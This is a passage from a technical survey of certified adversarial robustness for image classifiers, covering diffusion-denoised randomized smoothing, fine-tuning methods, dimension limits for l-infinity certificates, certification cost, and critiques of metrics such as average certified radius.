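| ResNet-110, Gaussian augmentation, no denoiser | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-110 behind the diffusion model | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Pretrained vision transformer behind the diffusion model | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |

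With the same classifier, the diffusion model does no better than training on noisy images. The improvement comes from the vision transformer, which has 87 million parameters and was pretrained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet before it was trained on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model makes such a classifier usable without retraining. The pattern on ImageNet is similar. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reran the method with a smaller and less accurate classifier than BEiT-large. Certified accuracy fell by 10 points to 61.0% at radius 0.5, and by 13 points to 41.4% at radius 1.

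### More denoising, or none

Two successors spend more computation on each noisy copy. DensePure (2022) runs the denoising process in several steps, repeats it with different random draws and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. DiffSmooth (2023) denoises once, makes several versions of the result by adding a little new noise, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on them. In both methods, this vote only determines the base classifier's answer for one noisy copy, and the certificate is computed from a separate vote across the noisy copies.

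Lei and colleagues compared them on 500 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Their own method, rRCM, has no separate denoiser. In the first training stage, the network receives the same image with the same noise at two neighbouring strengths, and learns to give both versions similar representations that differ from those of other images. It then learns to predict the class labels at one noise level, with a consistency penalty like that of Jeong and Shin.

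| Method | Time per image | Natural accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot diffusion | 3 min 52 s | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| DensePure, one run | 17 min 8 s | 76.6% | 57.0% | 38.0% | 17.0% |
| DensePure, five votes | 52 min 20 s | 77.8% | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% |
| DiffSmooth, 15 votes | 5 min 35 s | 69.8% | 62.2% | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| rRCM | 6 s | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% |

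DensePure's extra votes add under four points at radius 0.5, for more than 13 times the computation, and don't help at radius 1. rRCM is as large as the classifier in the one-shot method, so its lead at the larger radii and most of the time saved come from learning to handle noise inside one network. A deeper version, certified with 100,000 copies, reached 51.2% at radius 1, compared with 45.6% for the standard version, and this further gain is due to its size.

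In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) return to denoising in many steps, but let the input guide each step. They treat the steps as a sequence of differentially private computations, which lets them certify the whole process, and they report higher natural and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

### Light fine-tuning of large models

A pretrained classifier can also learn to handle noise directly by training only a small number of parameters. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, trained vision transformers on noisy images in three such ways. Prompt-tuning adds a few trainable inputs to each layer, and adapters insert small new layers. LoRA keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank-4 product, LoRA trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824.

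Fu and Wang found that a prompt-tuned transformer recognised noisy images better than the same transformer with a conventional denoiser in front of it, at every noise level they tried. Prompt-tuning also worked better for transformers than for a ResNet, which fits the idea that a large model already has most of what it needs to recognise noisy images. They report headline results of 98% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet but don't give a radius, so these results can't be compared with the figures here.

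Other researchers keep the diffusion model and fine-tune the classifier on its output. The denoised image is

x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise)

in the diffusion model's pixel range, so any error in the noise estimate has a larger effect at higher noise levels. At worst, the denoiser turns the image into a convincing picture of another class. Training on such pictures with the original label teaches the classifier something false.

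FT-CADIS, the method of Jang and colleagues, makes several denoised versions of a training image and trains the classifier only on those it still classifies correctly. If the classifier gets all of them right, the method treats the image as easy and also trains on adversarial examples near the denoised versions. FT-CADIS applies the idea of CAT-RS to a pretrained model. On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used LoRA to train 0.9 million parameters, about 1% of the classifier.

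An experiment on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 isolated the effect of the training objective by using the same vision transformer throughout. Plain fine-tuning on all denoised images gave 54.4% natural accuracy and 28.1% certified accuracy at radius 1. FT-CADIS raised certified accuracy to 32.5% but lowered natural accuracy to 48.1%. Applying its attack to every image, including those that the denoiser had ruined, made training collapse, with natural accuracy of 11.2%.

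Hedayatnia and colleagues look for the noise that the denoiser handles worst. Starting from random noise, they take one gradient step that raises the classifier's loss on the denoised image, then train the classifier on the result. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on random noise raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 23.0% to 42.8%, and choosing the noise adversarially raised it to 46.6%. Neither change added parameters or labelled images, so the gains are due to the training.

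### Results as of 2026

The table compares the best recent results with the two older reference points. As before, each entry uses the best noise level for that radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation (2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| One-shot diffusion, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 only (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
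| FT-CADIS (2024) | 80.3% | 68.0% | 39.9% | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| rRCM (2025), deeper version on ImageNet | 73.4% | 61.4% | 39.2% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial noise (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| HyCAS (2026) | 70.1% | 56.7% | 36.8% | 55.6% | 41.1% | 24.8% |

The adversarial noise method of Hedayatnia and colleagues has the highest ImageNet figures, but they certified only 100 images, so each figure could be off by nine or ten points. Jang and colleagues certified 1,000 images for their method, FT-CADIS, which gives a margin of about three points. The differences between the two methods on ImageNet are within these errors. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial noise method leads more clearly at radius 1, by 6.7 points, although its classifier is far smaller, while FT-CADIS leads by more than ten points at radius 0.25. A large pretrained classifier therefore matters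 most at small radii on CIFAR-10, and the training objective matters more at large ones.

On ImageNet, FT-CADIS beat the one-shot diffusion method with a classifier less than a third of the size, so its gain did not come from having more parameters. Extra data might explain part of it, because the FT-CADIS classifier had been trained on two billion captioned images. Hedayatnia and colleagues give a cleaner comparison, using the same 87-million-parameter classifier throughout. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62% without fine-tuning, 68% after fine-tuning with random noise and 74% after fine-tuning with adversarial noise, though this was again measured on 100 images.

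*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, a method that limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes and adds randomness inside the network's layers. Its certified radius is a quarter of the gap between the top score and the next highest. HyCAS did better than the other methods in the paper's comparison, but its results are well below those of the best diffusion-based methods, which the comparison did not include.

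*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports higher results than any of these, but they are for the ℓ1 norm. On CIFAR-10 it reports 76.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. The method computes class probabilities from a linear approximation of the network around the image, so its radii, unlike those from counted votes, depend on how good that approximation is.

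Every row of the table also overstates what a single classifier can achieve, because the best noise level is chosen separately for each radius. The FT-CADIS network that certified 71.9% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 had 81.1% natural accuracy, while the one that certified 39.4% at radius 2 had 66.2%. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level depend on the image. They prove that the certificate stays valid if σ is constant within the certified region around the image. To guarantee this, they also smooth the network that chooses σ, certify its choice, and take the smaller of the two radii. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half of the total.

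On ImageNet, their fine-tuned system had 74.0% natural accuracy and certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. In the same experiments, the corresponding figures for the one-shot diffusion method at a fixed σ of 0.5 were 74.4%, 64.4%, 52.4% and 0%. Choosing σ for each image therefore lowered certified accuracy by about four points at radii 0.5 and 1 but made some certificates at radius 2 possible. On CIFAR-10, certification took 60% longer than with a fixed noise level.

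## The limits of smoothing: dimension, norm and sampling cost

Nearly all the smoothing results so far concern the ℓ2 norm, whereas the box-based results concern the ℓ∞ norm. A simple conversion connects the two. If each of d values changes by at most ε, the whole change has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d. A smoothed classifier with a certified ℓ2 radius R is therefore also safe against ℓ∞ changes of up to

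R/√d

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of ε = 2/255 through an ℓ2 ball therefore requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and ε = 8/255 requires 1.74. On full-size ImageNet, with 150,528 values, even ε = 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52.

The conversion is wasteful because the ℓ2 ball touches the ℓ∞ box only at the box's corners. A ball of radius 0.43 also contains images in which a single pixel value has changed by 0.43, which an attacker limited to 2/255 cannot produce.

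### Both families on the same test

Salman and colleagues used this route in 2019 to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, with 86.2% natural accuracy. The IBP network in their comparison had 50.0% certified and 70.2% natural accuracy. Box-based methods have since improved, and the best certify about 65%, with natural accuracy of around 80%.

The 68.2% is from the best of all their networks, some of which had extra training data. Without extra data, they certified 73% of images at radius 0.25 and 58% at radius 0.5, which suggests about 62% at 0.43. FT-CADIS, a 2024 fine-tuning method, certified 68.0% at radius 0.5, and therefore at least that many at 2/255, but it starts from a classifier pretrained on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. With CIFAR-10 data alone, smoothing seems to have no clear advantage at this radius.

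At 8/255, box-based training certifies more images than smoothing. Smoothing needs a radius of 1.74 here, and the nearest that Salman and colleagues report is 1.75, where they certified 24% of images, or 25% with extra data. CROWN-IBP certified 33% in the same year, and the best interval-based figure is now close to 36%. A radius of 1.74 requires a lot of noise, because at σ = 0.5 the predicted class needs 99.97% of the votes. At σ = 1 it needs only 96%, but the plain 2019 network had a natural accuracy of just 47% at that noise level.

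On ImageNet, by contrast, smoothing does better, because box-based training has not scaled beyond small images. FT-CADIS, a smoothing method, certified 39.4% of full-size images at an ℓ2 radius of 2, which is large enough to include every change of up to 1/255 per pixel value. The best box-based networks certify about 14% at 1/255, on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The comparison is only rough because the image sizes differ.

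Unlike box-based certificates, smoothing certificates hold only with high probability, but the usual failure probability of 0.1% per image is too small to affect these comparisons.

### Why the radius shrinks with dimension

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms. In February 2020, three papers showed that for many norms this can't work much better than the conversion. They consider the ℓp norms, where the size of a change is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values raised to the power p. As p grows, this approaches the ℓ∞ norm. For p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to

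1/d^(1/2 − 1/p)

For p = 4, this divides the radius by 7 on CIFAR-10 and by 20 on ImageNet. For ℓ∞, the factors are 55 and 388. All three papers assume that the certificate uses only the class probabilities under noise, so it has to hold for every base classifier with those probabilities.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the simplest proof in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume every pixel value gets independent noise from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ. Their base classifier adds up all d pixel values and returns class A below some threshold and class B above another. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by dε. The noise in the sum has standard deviation only σ√d, because independent draws largely cancel, so a change of a few times σ/√d per pixel is enough to flip the vote.

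With two classes and a probability p for the leading one, they prove that the ℓ∞ radius is at most

σ/√(2d(1 − p))

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this bound is 5.1/255. Gaussian noise with the usual conversion already certifies 2.9/255, so a better distribution could not double the radius. The formula becomes loose as p approaches 1, but Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter one for a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. They also found on CIFAR-10 that, for a given σ, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy. Another shape from this family is therefore unlikely to allow much more noise.

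Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, including one that correlates the pixels, as long as it is the same for every image. A certificate can hold for every base classifier only if no classifier can reliably distinguish the noise from the same noise shifted by an allowed change. The noise must therefore spread at least about as far in the direction of each shift as the shift is long. The longest shifts in the ℓ∞ box have an ℓ2 length of ε√d, and at least d/2 of them are mutually orthogonal. By Pythagoras's theorem, the expected squared length of the noise must be at least proportional to ε²d², which averages to a variance proportional to ε²d for each of the d pixels. They prove that 99% of the pixels need this much noise, and conclude that dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d is almost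 the best way to get an ℓ∞ radius from smoothing.

The theorem describes how the required noise grows, but its constant is too small for the bound to be very informative on CIFAR-10. To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 when the top class leads the runner-up by 80 percentage points, the theorem requires a typical standard deviation of only 0.03 per pixel, while Gaussian noise needs 1.36.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result, which covers noise that varies with the image in any way. In the paper, a useful scheme must give nearby images similar distributions of noisy copies, so that the votes hardly change. It must also give images at least a distance of 1 apart distributions that some base classifier can distinguish, since otherwise smoothing would erase the difference between them. A scheme that meets both requirements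 roughly preserves distances when it turns images into distributions.

The ℓ∞ norm makes this impossible in high dimensions. If d changes each alter a different pixel value by 1, their sum has an ℓ∞ size of 1, whether each is added with a plus or a minus sign. But when size is measured by the distance between distributions, the sum of d changes of size 1 with random signs has an average size at least proportional to √d. Any way of turning images into distributions must therefore distort distances by a factor of about √d, and the certifiable radius shrinks by that factor. The same theorem implies that ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii can't grow with the dimension.

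### Noise for the ℓ1 norm

For the ℓ1 norm, uniform noise works better than Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues asked which noise shape loses the least probability when an attacker shifts it slightly. The best shape is a ball for ℓ2 attackers, which fits Gaussian noise, and a cube for ℓ1 attackers. Using a cube means adding noise drawn uniformly between −λ and λ to each pixel value.

A short calculation gives the certified radius for uniform noise. A shift moves the cube, and the noisy images that the old and new cubes share make up the fraction

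product over pixels i of (1 − |δᵢ|/2λ) ≥ 1 − ‖δ‖₁/2λ

where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i and ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 size of the whole change. The leading class can therefore lose at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ of its probability p, and it keeps its majority within an ℓ1 radius of

2λ(p − ½)

The table compares this with the ℓ1 radii for Gaussian and Laplace noise, all with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Noise | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
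|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Laplace | 0.08 | 0.57 | 1.38 |

Uniform noise is best when the vote is close and worst when it is nearly unanimous. Under the theorem of Yang and colleagues, the cube is optimal only for close votes, so finding the best noise overall required experiments. The next table gives their certified accuracies at the best noise level for each ℓ1 radius.

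| Dataset and noise | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |

Uniform noise performs best at every radius. A training penalty that makes the network's outputs more stable under noise raised the last figure from 25% to 39%.

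The same noise works very poorly against ℓ∞ attackers. If every pixel value shifts by 2λ/d, the noise cubes around the original and shifted images share only 37% of their volume. Kumar and colleagues prove that uniform noise can't certify an ℓ∞ radius of 2λ/d or more, however confident the vote. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.14/255. The ideal noise shape for ℓ∞ is a polytope so complicated that it is hard to sample from, but a ball approximates it to within a constant factor, so Gaussian noise is a sensible choice for ℓ∞ as well.

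### Ways around the barrier

One way around these limits is to use more information about the base classifier than its class probabilities. In Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the certified radius is tiny even though the smoothed prediction never changes. Repeating the vote with σ = 2 instead of 1 would show that the base classifier is not a half-space, because class A's share of the votes would rise from 51% to 74%, whereas for a half-space it would fall to 50.5%. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Dvijotham and others that uses many additional statistics of the base classifier. It gives larger radii but takes 100 times as long as the standard method, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether it can scale up.

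A second option is to reduce the number of dimensions before adding noise. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, no average of pixel values does either, so an ℓ∞ certificate for an image shrunk by averaging is also valid for the original. Shrinking an ImageNet photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 lowers the ℓ2 radius needed to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 from 1.52 to 0.43, but removes fine detail.

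A network can achieve something similar on the full image. Averaging a block of four pixels halves the noise, so a network that does this can tolerate twice as much noise as one that works on the shrunken image. This exposes a weakness in the impossibility results, because the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d only if the noise level stays fixed, and a larger picture of the same scene may tolerate more noise. Yang and colleagues exclude this possibility by requiring that any two images a distance of 1 apart remain distinguishable. In the ℓ∞ norm, that includes images that differ in a single pixel, which a classifier of photographs has no need to tell apart.

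The limit proved by Yang and colleagues still applies when the noise varies with the input, because their proof allows for this. Varying the noise can still help by giving each image a suitable noise level, but the standard certificate may no longer hold. Its proof compares noise around x with the same noise around x′. If σ is different at x′, a classifier may be able to distinguish the two by the length of the noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the noise has an average length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. Raising σ by 5% moves the average to 29.1, four standard deviations away. A base classifier could return one class for noisy copies close to x and another for copies farther away, so this small change in σ could reverse a nearly unanimous vote. On ImageNet, a change of 1% would be enough. The dual method of Sun and colleagues avoids the problem by certifying that σ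 stays constant around the image, so its guarantee for a single image still holds.

A third assumption is that every noisy copy is counted in the vote, even if it looks nothing like a real image. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard noisy copies outside some feasible set and take the vote among the rest. Putting a class's share of the remaining votes into the usual formula can give a wrong certificate, because the proportion of copies discarded changes as the attacker moves the image.

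Their counterexample uses a single number as input, with σ = 1. The system discards noisy values between −1 and 1 and labels the rest by their sign. At the input −0.1, the negative class has 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside radii computed this way for a published image classifier with a confidence filter.

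One valid alternative counts the discarded copies in the total. Suppose a system discards 90% of the copies, and 90% of the rest vote for the leading class. That class then has a probability of 0.09 and its rivals at most 0.01, so the certified radius is 0.49σ. Using the vote shares of 90% and 10% would have given 1.28σ. Khilji and colleagues prove that the vote shares are safe to use if the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With either method, the guarantee for a single image holds. But filtering doesn't remove the dimension barrier if the images can lie anywhere, because it is another way of making the noise depend on the input.

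### The cost of 100,000 votes

Certifying one image usually takes 100,000 passes through the base classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that this took about 10 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and two minutes for an ImageNet image on a fast graphics card. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 71 days. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took more than 11 minutes even with a compact network.

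Many of these passes are unnecessary. If the leading class has 51% of the votes, the radius is tiny and more samples barely increase it, while a nearly unanimous vote needs many samples to prove a large radius. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, therefore choose the sample size for each image:

1. Run 1,000 noisy copies and compute a range that probably contains the leading class's true probability.
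2. Look up the smallest sample size that would reduce the expected radius by at most 0.05 anywhere in that range, compared with 100,000 samples.
3. Draw the remaining samples and compute the radius as usual.

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method used about 22,000 samples per image on average. On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1, it averaged 26,000 and reduced the total time from 962 to 250 minutes. Using a fixed 26,000 samples for every ImageNet image took just as long but reduced the certified radius of some images by as much as 0.35. The fixed sample size also certified no images at radius 3.5, where the adaptive method certified 13.4%.

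The guarantee for a single image holds only approximately, because the final bound reuses the 1,000 pilot samples that determined the sample size, and the usual Clopper–Pearson bound assumes a size fixed in advance. Drawing a new sample for the final bound would fix this but would require 1,000 extra passes.

The 2024 paper on statistical estimation in smoothing offers a cleaner solution, a confidence sequence, a bound that stays valid whenever sampling stops. This keeps the full guarantee for each image. In the comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing*, it took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 40.9%, compared with 41.4% for the standard method.

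Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, from April 2026, avoids most of the passes through the network. It runs the network once on the clean image and computes a linear approximation of how the network's features change with the pixels. From this it derives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores under noise, which it replaces with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. It then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution instead of the network, and puts the leading class's share into the usual radius formula. This took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet, and was up to 494 times as fast as standard smoothing on the Raspberry Pi.

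The paper's certificates don't hold for the actual smoothed classifier, although the paper calls them formal guarantees. The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, and the radius makes no allowance for two other errors. One comes from treating the network as linear, which is a poor approximation for noise this large. The other is the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the Gaussian approximation, which the paper's theorem shows is small when the scores vary little.

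Laplace-Bridged Smoothing's fast certificates do not guarantee robustness for any single image, and the paper's own results show how large the error can be. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it reports 75.2% certified accuracy at radius 1 for a network trained without noise. The radius formula requires the correct class to get at least 97.7% of the votes on each of those images. But when the standard method ran such a network on noisy copies, it could confirm a correct majority on only 8.4% of images. If the network and test images were the same in both tests, most of the fast certificates were false.

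*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, from November 2026, explicitly trades that guarantee for speed. Its proxy certificate replaces the vote over many noisy copies with a faster test, such as whether the network's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The method uses unlabelled calibration images to set the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future images, such as 5%, will both pass the test and have a prediction changed by an attack. The calibration uses smoothing's bounds, so the limit also holds for attacked images.

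On ImageNet, at the small ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the proxy accepted 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for standard smoothing with 2,000 samples. The proxy test takes one pass instead of 1,950, but choosing the predicted class still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51. Running the full certificate on the images the proxy rejected raised the accepted share to 72.4%, with an average of 829 passes per image.

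The 5% limit is an average over images and over possible calibration sets, so a particular calibration set can give a higher rate. It also doesn't apply to each class or group of images separately, so the false approvals could fall mostly in one class, and an attacker who can choose target images could look for them there.

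## What certified accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which a verifier proves the network robust, so it depends on the verifier as well as the network. It is a lower bound on the share on which the network is actually robust, and it rises with a stronger verifier or more time to search for proofs.

### One network, several certified accuracies

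De Palma and colleagues checked each of their networks with three verifiers. The table gives the results for MTL-IBP, their weighted average of an attack loss and an interval bound loss. Within each row, only the verifier changes.

| Test | Intervals | Intervals and CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
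| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |

At 2/255, the complete verifier raises certified accuracy by 12 points over linear bounds, a larger gain than most new training methods have produced. At 8/255, the choice of verifier hardly matters because training with α = 0.5 had already made the network fit interval bounds.

Which of two networks has the higher certified accuracy can depend on the verifier. At 2/255, the tuned IBP network of Mao and colleagues has 54.22% certified accuracy with intervals and 55.99% with branch and bound. It scores higher than the MTL-IBP network under the two verifiers that need less compute, but seven points lower under branch and bound, the complete verifier.

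*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports a wider spread among incomplete verifiers on a network with one hidden layer, at ε = 0.1. A linear relaxation certified 12.31% of inputs, a second-order cone relaxation 52.31% and a semidefinite relaxation 86.15%. The semidefinite method took five and a half hours per image and the cone method 19 seconds. The percentages are consistent with a test on only 65 images, but the differences are so large that the small sample hardly matters.

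Time limits also vary. De Palma and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds per image for their main results and 600 for a later comparison, and their program could stop early if an image seemed likely to time out. Other groups allow 1,000 seconds. If verification times out, the image counts as a failure, even if the network is robust there.

Adversarial accuracy is an upper limit on the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, so its gap from certified accuracy is the most a better verifier could add. That gap is at most two points for the tuned SABR network of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, but as much as 72 points for their PGD-trained network. A weak attack sets the upper limit too high because it misses adversarial examples. De Palma and colleagues ran a 40-step PGD attack, then repeated a 500-step attack with many random settings, and also tested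 inputs chosen using the verifier's bounds.

### How researchers report smoothing results

Randomized smoothing gives each image its own radius, so its results form a curve of certified accuracy against radius. The curve drops to zero at about 3.8σ, the largest radius the method can certify. An abstention counts as an error.

Cohen and colleagues call the measure approximate certified accuracy because each certificate may be false with probability up to η. They set η to 0.001 for each image separately. If 500 certificates each failed independently at that rate, the chance that all of them were valid would be only 61%. This has little effect on the reported accuracy, since one false certificate in 500 changes it by 0.2 percentage points.

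Researchers typically certify only 1% of the ImageNet validation set because of the time it takes, according to *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023). That is only 500 images, so many of the published differences between methods on ImageNet could be due to chance.

Most comparisons also use the best noise level for each radius. Cohen and colleagues made this visible by reporting each classifier's natural accuracy beside its result. The convention is reasonable for someone who chooses a radius before building a classifier. Box-based training also uses a separate network for each ε.

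Smoothing results depend on the certification procedure too. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the simplified radius formula understates robustness most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many classes. More votes also allow larger radii for the same classifier, much as a longer time limit allows a verifier to certify more inputs.

### Average certified radius

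A curve is awkward to rank, so many papers reduce it to the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with wrong predictions counted as zero:

ACR = (1/n) · sum over the correctly classified images of their certified radius

where n is the number of test images. This equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy. A classifier that certifies every image at radius 0.5 has an ACR of 0.5. One that certifies a fifth of the images at radius 3 and gets the rest wrong has an ACR of 0.6, although it is useless for most images.

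Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using average certified radius (ACR). They reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these proposed their own model and claimed a new state of the art, and seven of the ten based that claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

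Their theoretical argument begins with a classifier that returns the same class for every image. All its votes agree, so its certified radius, and therefore its ACR, grows without limit as the number of votes rises. This is unlikely to be a problem on CIFAR-10. With the usual 100,000 votes at σ = 1, a constant classifier would have an ACR of 0.38, because it is right on a tenth of the images. It would need about 150 million votes per image to match the 0.53 of a network trained with plain Gaussian noise.

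The problem does occur when there are only two classes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image, with σ = 1 and equally common classes.

| Votes per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% of votes correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of votes grows. Beyond 200 votes, the constant classifier stays ahead, although it misclassifies half the images.

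ACR also rewards progress on easy images far more than progress on hard ones. If pA is the correct class's share of the votes, the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) rises with pA at the rate

σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(pA))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This rate is 2.5σ when pA is one half and about 3,600σ near the ceiling. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds as much to ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Below one half, an improvement adds nothing.

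To see whether this had influenced training methods, Sun and colleagues used the average size of the loss gradient to compare how strongly easy images (pA above one half) and hard images (pA below one half) affect a network's weights. The average for easy images was 0.45 times that for hard ones with Gaussian augmentation, and 4.28 times with CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR of the methods they compared.

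They then tried to raise ACR deliberately by favouring easy images, with three changes to Gaussian augmentation. After a warm-up phase, they discarded training images with a low pA. They showed the remaining images more often if their estimated radius was larger. They also replaced random noise with noise of the same length, whose direction an attack had changed to make misclassification more likely. The table shows the result on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy at four radii.

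| Training | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Favouring easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% |

As ACR rises down the table, natural accuracy falls by more than nine points. The deliberately lopsided method had the highest ACR at all three noise levels on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of earlier methods' ACR gain over Gaussian augmentation.

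The older methods have some merit despite the experiment's results. CAT-RS raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 23.7% to 38.5%, a real improvement for anyone who needs that radius, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. Their own results also include an exception to their claim that all the methods with higher ACR sacrifice hard images. On ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS matched the natural accuracy of Gaussian augmentation and had higher certified accuracy at all the other radii.

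Ignoring hard images doesn't always do harm. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, discarding them and favouring the easiest of the remaining images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 54.6% and left natural accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.1% compared with 81.3%. Natural accuracy fell mainly when adversarial noise was added.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius when the number of votes is fixed, and the whole distribution of pA over the test set when it varies. One classifier is then clearly better if, for every p from one half to 1, it has a larger share of images with pA of at least p. Often neither classifier meets this condition. In the table, for example, Gaussian augmentation is ahead of CAT-RS at radius 0.25 but behind at 0.5. A single number like ACR can still rank such classifiers because it gives each radius a fixed weight, but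 its weights favour a few very large radii over many moderate ones.

### Changes and images that a certificate doesn't cover

A valid certificate covers every change up to a given size in one norm, but not larger changes, even if they look harmless. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a box-based certificate at that radius doesn't apply.

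Changing the norm also leaves gaps. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the general conversion. For images with d values, a certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm guarantees safety in the ℓq norm only up to

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, where d is the number of input values. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, because changing a single pixel value by 9/255 takes the image outside the certified box.

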